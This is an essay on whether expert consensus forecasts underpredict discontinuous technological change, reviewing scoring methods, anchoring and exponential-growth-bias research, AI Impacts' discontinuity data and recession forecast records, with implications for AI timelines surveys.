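# Do expert consensus forecasts underpredict discontinuous change? The scored record and what it implies for AI timelines surveys

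## What a consensus forecast is and what counts as discontinuous change

A consensus forecast is a single answer, usually a median or a mean, that a survey's organisers compute from many experts' answers to one question. Governments, companies and research groups rely on these forecasts to plan for unknowns such as the price of solar power in fifteen years, sea level in 2100, or the date when machines will be able to do most human work. A common complaint is that experts as a group expect the future to be too much like the recent past, so their consensus forecast is too low or too late whenever something changes fast. Many old forecasts have now come due, so anyone can check this complaint against the outcomes.

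People who plan by a survey's median date need to know whether such medians tend to be too late or are only uncertain. A planner should move the date earlier if medians tend to be too late, but should widen the range around it without moving its centre if they are only uncertain. The published median does not show which correction is needed. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, cites surveys of AI researchers as evidence that timelines are uncertain. The median date in those surveys for machines that outperform workers at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The plan also cites the historical rarity of sudden leaps in technology as one reason to expect AI capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with the resources that go into them.

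### How many answers become one number

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from specialists. The organisers write a question, ideally one precise enough that a stranger could later tell whether the event had happened. Each expert answers, usually with a range or a set of probabilities. The organisers then combine the answers into one forecast using a stated method, called a pooling rule, and publish the result.

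The choice of pooling rule can greatly change the consensus forecast. Suppose five experts expect a machine to reach the market in 2032, 2035, 2040, 2055 and 2090. The median, or middle answer, is 2040, and the mean is 2050. If the most doubtful expert had said 2290 instead of 2090, the median would still be 2040, but the mean would be 2090.

Single dates also hide each expert's own uncertainty, so better surveys ask for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. An expert who gives the machine a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080 has stated three quantiles, and the 50% one, 2040, is that expert's median. A plan based only on the median leaves out the 10% chance of arrival by 2030, which matters a lot if being unprepared would do serious harm.

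Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Checking this takes many forecasts, since a single event either happens or doesn't. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) fitted statistical models to estimate the chance that the best electronic components on sale would improve substantially in a given year. One model produced 122 predictions between 20% and 30%, with an average of 24.0%, but the improvement came in only 10.7% of those cases. That model overpredicted change, and the same comparison could show whether expert panels underpredict it, as critics suspect.

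The Brier score puts the accuracy of a whole set of probabilities into one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. Give 0.92 to something that happens and 0.34 to something that doesn't, and the squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.1156, for a score of 0.061. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by shading their real opinion. His ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for somebody who said 30% every time, which was how often it rained. (He counted rain and no-rain separately, so both figures need halving before anyone compares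 them with modern ones.)

A Brier score squares each error, so it cannot show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Measuring that tendency requires the signed error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. If a panel forecasts 10 units three years running and the outcomes are 14, 13 and 15, the errors average +4. If the outcomes are 14, 6 and 10, the errors average zero, even though two of the forecasts missed by 4 units. For arrival dates, underpredicting progress gives a negative error. If experts expect a machine in 2040 and it arrives in 2033, the error is −7 years.

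### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and projections

Critics fault experts for some numbers that the publishers say were never forecasts. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, defines a forecast as an attempt to predict the future as accurately as the available information allows, and a goal or target as what somebody would like to happen. If a government pledges 30 gigawatts of wind power by 2030 and gets 20, it has missed its target, but its experts may have expected 20.

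Projections and scenarios are harder to score. In a talk, the MIT energy modeller Sergey Paltsev (2016) defined a projection as an "if-then" statement about what could happen under some conditions, and a scenario as a projection of what could happen rather than a prediction of what will. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) says in a notice attached to its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* that the outcomes are not predictions, and most of the report's cases account only for laws and regulations in force by December 2025. A year earlier, the agency acknowledged that policy rarely stays the same for long, but defended holding laws constant as a baseline for measuring the effect of new ones (EIA 2025). The International Energy Agency also maintains that none of its scenarios is a forecast (IEA 2025).

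Even climate scientists use "prediction" and "projection" inconsistently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "prediction" for a probable development and "projection" for a possible one. But in a survey of climate scientists reported in Bray (2013), *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, about 28% tied "projection" to probable developments and about 16% tied "prediction" to merely possible ones. In the discussion under Bray's post, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that a projection is just a "what if" prediction, which can be tested once its condition has come true. Hans von Storch, Bray's co-author on an earlier survey, replied that possible and probable are different things and should have different words.

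Von Storch is right about the vocabulary, but Pielke's rule is more useful for scoring forecasts. If new subsidies cause a boom, that does not refute a projection that assumed no new subsidies. But if the assumed conditions held and the number was still far off, calling the projection a "scenario" does not excuse the error. A planner who treated the central case as the expected future also faces the consequences of that error, whatever the publisher called it.

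### Growth, breaks and jumps

A steep curve alone shouldn't be enough to call a change discontinuous, though people often think it is. The three quantities below all start at 100 and end far above where a cautious forecaster might have put them.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 | 538 | 753 |
| Trend break | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 186 | 261 | 365 |
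| Jump | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 380 | 418 | 459 |

Discontinuous change means a trend break or a jump, not steady exponential growth. Steady exponential growth is growth by a roughly constant percentage each year, here 40%. It looks sudden on an ordinary scale but makes a straight line on a logarithmic one. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a quantity grows or falls. Here, growth rises from 10% a year to 40% after year 3. A jump is a sudden shift in level. In the bottom row, the quantity nearly triples in year 4 and then returns to growing by 10% a year. That increase would have taken eleven years at the earlier rate. One year of growth was expected anyway, so the jump puts the quantity ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

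In the top row, a forecaster at year 3 can predict year 6 correctly from the data by multiplying by 1.4 three times. A forecaster who instead adds last year's increase of 78 three times gets about 510, a third below the true 753, and will probably be too low again next year. This is a form of anchoring, which means starting from a salient value, such as last year's figure, and adjusting too little from it. In the other two rows, the best forecast for year 6 from the first four numbers is 177, but the outcomes were 365 and 459, and nothing in those four numbers indicated that the outcomes would be so much higher.

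So a forecaster who misses exponential growth has misread the record and can correct the error with arithmetic. One who misses a trend break or a jump lacked information from outside the series, which perhaps nobody had, and the remedy is a wider range that reflects how often such changes happen. A forecaster who then updates the level and keeps the old 10% growth rate will be right again after a jump, but will fall further behind every year after a trend break.

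One commenter on a LessWrong post about technological discontinuities thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change was nearly useless, because with enough hindsight some metric will make anything look continuous, even the arrival of the coronavirus. On this view, the important question is whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to act. That is a fair point about consequences, but it doesn't help us judge forecasters, because that depends on what they could have inferred from the data at the time.

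First, progress often looks step-like up close. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 49 of 63 episodes of substantial improvement in electronic components lasted a single observed year. But their threshold was a 1.26-fold gain, which is about two and a half years of progress for a quantity growing 10% a year, too little to make much difference to a long-range forecast. Second, whether a change counts as discontinuous depends on what progress is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes no large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort, but allows that AI systems doing AI research could increase that effort so quickly that progress jumps relative to calendar time, which is the scale survey forecasts use.

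### How often jumps happen

The rarity that DeepMind's plan appeals to comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last updated substantially in 2020. What the group calls a discontinuity is a jump in the sense above. (Innovation researchers use the word more loosely. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) draws from their literature such concepts as technologically important inventions and inventions that belong to a new paradigm, neither of which requires a number to leave its trend.)

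For each new data point, AI Impacts calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and is now 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* adds that a century of stagnation followed by a catch-up does not count. The group recorded jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and called a jump "robust" when a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

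The 38 trends studied, from about 21 areas of technology, contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large jumps were also robust. Ten historical events accounted for those 14 jumps.

Nuclear weapons are the starkest example of discontinuous change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over roughly a thousand years, and that the first atomic bombs were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled some 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. By the same measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of sending a short message by 2,085 years, though a ship would still have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words. The first non-stop flight across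 the Atlantic, in 1919, beat ocean liners by a similar kind of leap, but the cause was gradual. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross. Grace thinks that someone following rocket development could have foreseen the comparable jump from intercontinental missiles in 1957.

Several famous inventions, including penicillin, the cotton gin and the printing press, produced no robust jump in the metrics the group checked. The two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, also showed no robust jump.

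The results depend on the earlier trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth rate had been rising, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

Trend breaks were about as common as large robust jumps. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The maximum temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new material produced a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, after which the rate was 5.7 degrees a year. Land speed records had a trend break without any jump of ten years against the long-run trend. Their rate of progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first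 jet-propelled vehicles.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, and the average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts offers these figures only as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it gathered some ninety suggestions of technologies that might have moved abruptly and picked cases partly on that basis. Some errors lower the figures instead, since the researchers did not follow every trend through its whole history. The figures also depend on the mix of metrics, since features of single products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other metrics averaged 0.7.

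In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that hadn't been compiled to find discontinuities. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia entries, he judged that 12 of them had a "big" discontinuity. He then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10%, and he too arrived at about 0.1% a year. Because the one-third was a guess, the agreement is weaker support than it appears.

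The best available estimate of the rate of century-sized jumps is one in a thousand per year, or about 2% over a twenty-year forecast. Jumps of ten to a hundred years would also be enough to make a survey's median date badly wrong, but their frequency is less certain. AI Impacts counted 49 of them but judged only 6 robust, presumably because smaller departures are harder to tell from noise. Century-sized jumps are too rare to explain a habit of forecasting too little change. If expert panels do have that habit, the more likely causes are that they failed to extrapolate exponential growth and were slow to recognise trend breaks.

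## How to tell a biased forecast from an honest miss

Lists of famous surprises and the forecasts that missed them are weak evidence that experts expect too little change, though people often cite such lists. A surprise is an outcome far from what people expected, so choosing cases by how surprising they were selects for misses. Even an unbiased forecaster would do badly on those cases.

### Why an unbiased forecaster misses jumps

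Suppose a quantity grows by 10 units in nine years out of ten and by 60 in the other, and nobody can predict which year will bring the jump. A forecaster who knows these odds exactly still has to publish one number. The median outcome is 10, and the mean is 15 (150 units over ten years). The signed errors are as follows.

| | Honest median forecast (10) | Honest mean forecast (15) |
|---|---|---|
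| Jump years | +50 | +45 |
| Ordinary years | 0 | −5 |
| Average over all years | +5 | 0 |

A critic who looked only at the jump years would call both forecasts biased. Over all years, the mean forecast is unbiased, while the median forecast is too low by an average of 5 units a year, a third of the true average growth. The forecaster who published the median has no false beliefs. The shortfall comes entirely from skew, because rare large outcomes raise the mean without changing the median.

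Whether the median or the mean is the better forecast depends on the scoring rule. The median forecast has the smaller average absolute error (5 against 9), and the mean forecast has the smaller average squared error (225 against 250). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that this holds generally, so a scorer has to know which of the two the forecasters were reporting. The fair test of a median is to count the outcomes on each side of it. No more than half should fall above it and no more than half below, and the forecast of 10 meets both conditions.

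Forecasts of arrival dates are usually skewed toward late dates. For example, an expert might give a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. If those probabilities are sound, the mean arrival date is later than the median of 2040. So if a panel's median dates keep turning out too late, the difference between medians and means can't explain the error.

### The forecaster's dilemma

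Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show how badly selecting on outcomes can mislead. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could foresee and random noise. The foreseeable part accounted for a third of the variance. Their "perfect" forecaster reported exactly the foreseeable part, while their "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, on a scale where the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

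Over all cases, the perfect forecaster's average absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. This is the forecaster's dilemma. If the public checks forecasts only after something extreme has happened, a forecaster does best by predicting calamity every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks an exaggerated forecast while things stay calm, but its maker gets the credit if disaster comes. Forecasters can also be punished for the opposite error. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for not having warned the public, though the scientists were later acquitted.

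The simulation also shows why forecasts look flat next to outcomes. An efficient forecast, meaning one that makes full use of what its maker knew, leaves errors that have no correlation with the forecast itself. Therefore

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors.

In the simulation, the outcomes have a variance of 1, of which the perfect forecast accounts for 1/3 and its errors for 2/3. When the outcome was 3, the perfect forecast averaged only 1, which looks like underprediction. But when the perfect forecast was 1, the outcomes also averaged 1, as they should for an unbiased forecast. Lerch and colleagues therefore recommend sorting cases by the forecast, never by the outcome. A chart in which the experts' line is smoother than the line for actual outcomes is not evidence of anchoring.

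People who care mainly about extremes can still score forecasts fairly by asking for the probability that the outcome will pass a high threshold and scoring every answer, including those for cases where the outcome stayed below it. When Lerch and colleagues did this for all thresholds above the top-5% mark, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

The dilemma fades when most of the outcome is foreseeable, so it is a poor excuse for experts who repeatedly miss steady exponential growth.

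### Four tests for anchoring

The simplest legitimate test is the average signed error over all cases:

average error = (1/n) × Σ(A − F),

where A is the outcome, F the forecast and n the number of forecasts. It should be close to zero for honest means. It detects anchoring well when a quantity keeps moving in one direction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that professional forecasters' average prediction for the ten-year US Treasury yield, three quarters ahead, was too high by about half a percentage point between 1992 and 2016. Interest rates were falling for much of that time, and they think the forecasters had adjusted only partly to the trend. But if a quantity goes up and down, anchoring makes forecasts too low on the way up and too high on the way down, and the errors cancel.

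A check on stated ranges needs only a count:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside the range) / n.

If experts are well calibrated, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their 80% ranges. If the ranges in twenty independent forecasts contain only twelve of the outcomes, the experts were probably overconfident, since well-calibrated experts would do that badly only about 3% of the time. If the other eight outcomes all lie above their ranges, the ranges were also too low. This test requires published ranges, which are often missing. Krüger and Plett (2022) had to construct ranges for German and US growth statistically because, they note, institutions typically publish their successive forecasts of a given year's growth without any measure of uncertainty.

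Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, designed a test for anchoring in particular. Suppose forecasters really expect E but publish a compromise between E and the last observed value, P:

F = (1 − w)E + wP,

where w is the weight on the anchor. The published forecast then covers only part of the distance from P to E, and the part it leaves out is proportional to the part it covers. One can estimate that proportion, γ, by regressing the surprise on the gap between the forecast and the last value:

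A − F = a + γ(F − P) + noise, with w = γ/(1 + γ).

Suppose last month's figure was 10 and forecasters expect 20 but publish 16. They have moved 6 from the anchor and stopped 4 short of what they expect, so γ is 4/6, or 0.67, and the weight on the anchor is 4/10, or 40%. The constant a absorbs any constant error in one direction, including the error an honest median forecast produces when skew is constant, so such an error does not show up as anchoring.

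Campbell and Sharpe ran the regression on consensus forecasts of ten monthly US economic figures, up to March 2006. Using last month's value as the anchor, they found that γ was positive for all ten and clearly so for six. For consumer confidence it was 0.71, which implies that forecasters put a weight of about 40% on the previous figure. For retail sales it was 0.25, which implies a weight of 20%. The average errors were mostly near zero, so the simpler test of checking the average error would have missed this bias. Bond traders seem to have anticipated it, because yields responded only to the part of each surprise that the regression could not predict. Campbell and Sharpe are cautious about the cause, because a regression can't show whether forecasters stay close to a well-known number out of mental habit or because their careers reward it.

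The remaining test uses revisions, so it needs forecasters to answer the same question at least twice. If each forecast already contains everything its maker knows, only fresh news can move it, and one revision gives no clue to the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices and found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used revisions to predict errors instead:

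A − F(new) = a + b[F(new) − F(old)] + noise.

A positive b means that forecasters revised their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. For US inflation, b was about 1.2, so the consensus moved less than half as far as the news warranted. Across 13 economic variables, b averaged about 0.7.

These estimates assume that one coefficient fits the whole period. According to the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), the economist Stillwagon found that the conclusions for US forecasts reverse once the regression allows for structural breaks. That is a serious challenge, particularly for anyone using such a coefficient to correct a forecast about a changing technology.

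### Hasty individuals and a slow consensus

A consensus can be sluggish even if no individual expert is. Bordalo and colleagues ran the error-on-revision regression on both the average and individual forecasts for 22 US series. For the average forecast, b was positive in 17 series, nine of them significantly at the 5% level. For individual forecasts, b was negative in 14 series, eight of them significantly, so individuals typically revised too far. For nominal GDP, b was +0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals. Individuals underreacted in a few series, including unemployment and short-term interest rates.

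The two findings are compatible if experts notice different things. Suppose an outcome is the sum of ten unrelated pieces of news, and each of ten forecasters sees a different one. In a year when every piece is worth +1, each forecaster overreacts and raises the forecast by 1.5. The consensus then rises by only 1.5 while the outcome rises by 10, because no forecaster reacts to the nine pieces they didn't see.

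Some of this may have little to do with psychology. *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros* (2020) also finds widespread overreaction in individual US forecasts, but it makes them only slightly less efficient. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) can reproduce the results of such tests with forecasters who update rationally but find revising burdensome and have strategic reasons to care about what they publish. A planner who uses only the consensus can correct it without knowing the cause. But telling each expert to be bolder could be the wrong remedy, since many already overreact to their own information.

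### What the recession record shows

Recessions provide the longest record of how consensus forecasts perform at turning points. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In April of the year before, the private-sector consensus had predicted a fall in only 5 of those 153 cases.

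The famous figure of 148 missed recessions out of 153 counts only the years when a recession happened. With a recession in one year out of eight, an honest central forecast for nearly any country is growth. Grouping the cases by forecast gives a fairer picture. Economists predicted 13 recessions that early, and 5 of them happened. They predicted growth 1,293 times, and a recession followed in 11% of those cases, almost exactly the base rate. The early forecasts therefore contained almost no information about which countries were heading for a recession, which reflects ignorance rather than bias.

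The size of the errors doesn't show whether the forecasts were biased either. In recession years, growth came in 5.85 percentage points below the forecast from the previous April. Forecasts for all the other years would need to have been too low by only 0.8 points on average to balance that. There is some sign that the errors did not balance. Averaged over all years, forecasts started at about 3% for advanced economies and about 4.5% for emerging economies, then drifted down over the next two years. If each forecast were an unbiased mean of the possible outcomes, revisions should average out to zero, so the early forecasts look too optimistic, though the 2009 crash weighs heavily in the average.

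The revision test, which uses all 1,306 cases, is the best evidence that forecasters adjust too slowly. When the consensus moved by one point between October and the following April, it moved by another 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the next October. The figure for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts was 0.21. Forecasters had therefore made only part of the adjustment by April.

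An and colleagues also report that this rigidity disappears in recession years, when the coefficient falls to about 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But splitting the sample by what later happened brings back the selection problem, so this result isn't good evidence that forecasters become less rigid in a crisis.

The same is true of booms. In December of unusually good years, the consensus was still about 1.5 points too low, which An and colleagues take as support for the view that forecasters are reluctant to absorb both good and bad news. But even an efficient forecast would be too low in years chosen for their high growth, although the gap should be small when the year is nearly over.

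### Many questions with one cause

The 153 recessions provide far fewer than 153 independent tests of the forecasters. Forty fell in 2009, after a single financial crisis, and all 153 fell in 18 calendar years. An economist who failed to foresee the crisis missed the recessions in Germany, Mexico and Thailand for the same reason.

A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that n related ones are worth:

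effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the forty recessions of 2009 count as about two independent cases, and adding more countries could never raise the number above two. Even if r is only 0.1, they count as about eight.

Agreement between forecasters should be discounted in a similar way. The IMF missed 147 of the 153 recessions at the same early date, but its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private consensus, so its failure adds little independent evidence. Bordalo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their 22 series are not all independent, because four variables appear twice and several interest rates move together. To check the reliability of their results for individual forecasters, they resampled the data in blocks of 20 quarters, which keeps neighbouring quarters together.

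Long-range forecasts overlap as well. Ten-year forecasts from 2000 and 2001 share nine of their ten years, so one boom can make several consecutive annual forecasts wrong. Similarly, a single advance in training methods could settle thirty questions about AI benchmarks at once. The same discount applies to good records. A panel that forecast well through a decade without a trend break has shown that it can extrapolate, but it has not been tested on the kind of change that critics say experts underpredict.

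## How individual experts extrapolate from the recent past

A person asked to forecast a quantity usually recalls a recent figure, decides how the quantity has been changing, adjusts the figure to match and then puts a range around the result. Any of these steps can go wrong. The recalled figure may be out of date, which matters most when growth is fast. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment from March 2020, when the number of coronavirus patients in the United States was doubling every three days, so a week-old figure was about a fifth of the current one. The person may also assume linear growth for a quantity that compounds, or adjust too little. Even if the central guess is good, the range around it may be too narrow.

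### Three anchors

A forecaster can anchor on the last level, the last yearly increment or the last growth rate, and these produce very different forecasts within a few years. Suppose a quantity rose from 75 last year to 100 this year. Anchoring on the level gives a forecast of 100 five years from now. Adding the increment of 25 each year gives 225, and repeating the growth rate of one third gives 100 × (4/3)⁵, or about 421.

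The table shows the signed error of each forecast, so a positive number means that the forecast was too low.

| What happens next | Value after five years | Last level (100) | Last increment (225) | Last growth rate (421) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth of 33% a year | 421 | +321 | +196 | 0 |
| Trend break up, to 67% a year | 1,286 | +1,186 | +1,061 | +865 |
| Trend break down, to 10% a year | 161 | +61 | −64 | −260 |
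| Jump: triples in the first year, then 33% a year | 948 | +848 | +723 | +527 |

Under steady exponential growth, only the last growth rate gives the right forecast. All three anchors fail to predict an upward trend break or a jump, though the growth rate comes closest. If growth slows, the growth rate gives the worst of the three forecasts, which is far too high.

The last growth rate is also a poor basis for a forecast just after a jump. In the bottom row, the quantity goes from 100 to 300 in one year. A forecaster who assumed it would keep tripling every year would predict 72,900 five years later, when the true figure would be 1,264.

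### Experiments on anchoring and growth

Even an irrelevant number can anchor people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune being spun. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

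People also anchor on their own incomplete calculations. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Students who saw the numbers in rising order gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw them in falling order, which starts with larger products, gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little. A forecaster who calculates a year or two of growth and guesses the rest could easily adjust too little in the same way.

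In a classic 1975 experiment on growth, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly rising series of numbers. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), about 90% of the answers were below half the correct value, and two thirds were below a tenth of it. Wagenaar and Timmers explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people correctly applied a constant multiplier, but it typically reflected less than a fifth of the true exponent. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value four steps later is about 8,100. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would multiply by only 1.22 each time and get about 330, which is less than the 520 they would get by adding the last increment, 93, four times.

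Wagenaar and Timmers found that people extrapolated growth less accurately when they saw more data points. They showed 128 psychology students the same curves as three, five or seven points and allowed 20 seconds for each problem. For the series above, the equations they fitted to the answers give about 780 for students who saw three points and 320 for those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when the points are closer together. If so, monthly figures may make a technology's growth look slower than yearly figures do.

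Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but their answers were too low for noisy exponential curves. Their difficulty was with compounding, so reluctance to extrapolate can't be the whole explanation.

Wagenaar and Timmers locate the error in reading the pattern, before any calculation. But people also go wrong when they already know the growth rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, about 115 people estimated the spread of a disease from a stated daily rate. At 9% a day the correct answer was 12,923 cases and the median guess was 5,000. At 26% a day the correct answer was 999,253 and the median guess was 15,000. These figures imply a start of about 970 cases and thirty days of growth, so simply adding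 the first day's increase thirty times would give about 3,600 and 8,600. The typical participant did only a little better than that. (Stating the growth as a doubling time reduced the error.)

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) calls this exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. It uses US household surveys that asked what people would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the debt shrinks with every payment. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for many other differences between them. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) estimates that about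 a third of people in a representative US sample ignored compounding completely. The bias is therefore not limited to artificial, timed tasks.

### Whether expertise removes the errors

*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found exponential growth bias in both groups across four experiments. Both clearly underestimated the effect of growth rates above 1%, though experts did so by less, and paying participants for accuracy made no difference. In one task, quoted by Econlib (2009), participants estimated the total growth produced by 5% a year over 25 years. The correct answer was 238.64%, but around 90% of participants answered too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the correct value. Adding 5% twenty-five times gives 125%, which is within that range, so most participants' answers were below even the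 simple sum.

Anchoring appears to be at least as persistent. The professional forecasts in Campbell and Sharpe's test typically gave about 30% too much weight to the recent past, even though economists have computers and strong reasons to be accurate. In *Heuristic Vetoing*, a supposed probability that a target was present overrode what both trained camouflage-breakers and novices could see. Every novice could detect the target without that information, but with it they performed at chance. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* studied researchers who rated papers they had cited and found no significant evidence that knowing a paper better changed the anchors' effect. This evidence is weaker because a real difference can fail to reach significance.

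People are also poor judges of when they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with arithmetic, and the amount participants would pay was almost unrelated to how much the help would have benefited them.

These experiments probably overstate how badly an expert with a spreadsheet would do. The spreadsheet compounds correctly, so the expert only has to judge which growth rate to enter and how long it will last. The experimenters settled those questions in advance. Wagenaar and Timmers, for example, told students to assume that the process would go on uninhibited. Real growth often levels off as markets fill or materials run short, so an expert may have good reasons to forecast a slowdown, and a forecast below the exponential curve isn't enough to show bias. The evidence is stronger if experts predict a slowdown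 every year and none occurs.

### Ranges that are too narrow

An expert whose central guess is unbiased can still give a range that is far too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. In most of these studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside the ranges. Sophisticated participants made the same error, and scoring rules that rewarded calibration did not eliminate it. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error partly to anchoring, in which people set each end of the range by starting from their best estimate and adjusting too little.

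If that explanation is right, a question that doesn't start people from their best estimate should produce less confident answers. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, or a 10% chance of being too low. The values were wrong in the stated direction 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was above or below the true value. Odds matching the first group's would have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. This group was slightly too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. Much of the overconfidence therefore came from the form of the question.

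Compounding makes it even harder to give good ranges, because uncertainty about growth rates produces a lopsided range. Suppose a quantity now at 100 has an even chance each year of growing by two-thirds or not at all. After five years the mean is 421, but the value could be as low as 100 (321 below the mean) or as high as 1,286 (865 above it). Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden skewness*, paid participants to judge growth processes with random shocks like these. A large majority strongly underestimated the asymmetry or ignored it, and they also made the spread too narrow. Experts who make the same errors will mostly leave out very large outcomes, even if their central forecast is sound.

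### Pressures toward optimism

Several factors lead experts to expect too much change, including the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to finish sooner than they do. Tversky and Kahneman trace at least part of such optimism to anchoring. They describe a study in which most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row, from a bag with 90% red marbles, to betting on a single draw with an even chance, even though the seven draws have only a 48% chance of success. People seem to have started from 90% and adjusted down too little. Developing a new product also requires every step in a series to succeed, so developers who are confident about each step can be much too confident about the whole project.

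People are too pessimistic when only one of several events has to happen. The chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with only 10% red is 52%, but most people preferred the even bet. A technology that could arrive by any of several independent routes resembles the seven-draw bet, and experts who judge each route unlikely may underestimate the chance that at least one will work.

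People can also read too much into a single impressive result. In another study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, some participants rated one practice lesson by a student teacher, while others predicted the teacher's standing five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of how someone will teach five years later. Experts who have just watched a striking demonstration could make the same mistake, as could journalists who report on the demonstration.

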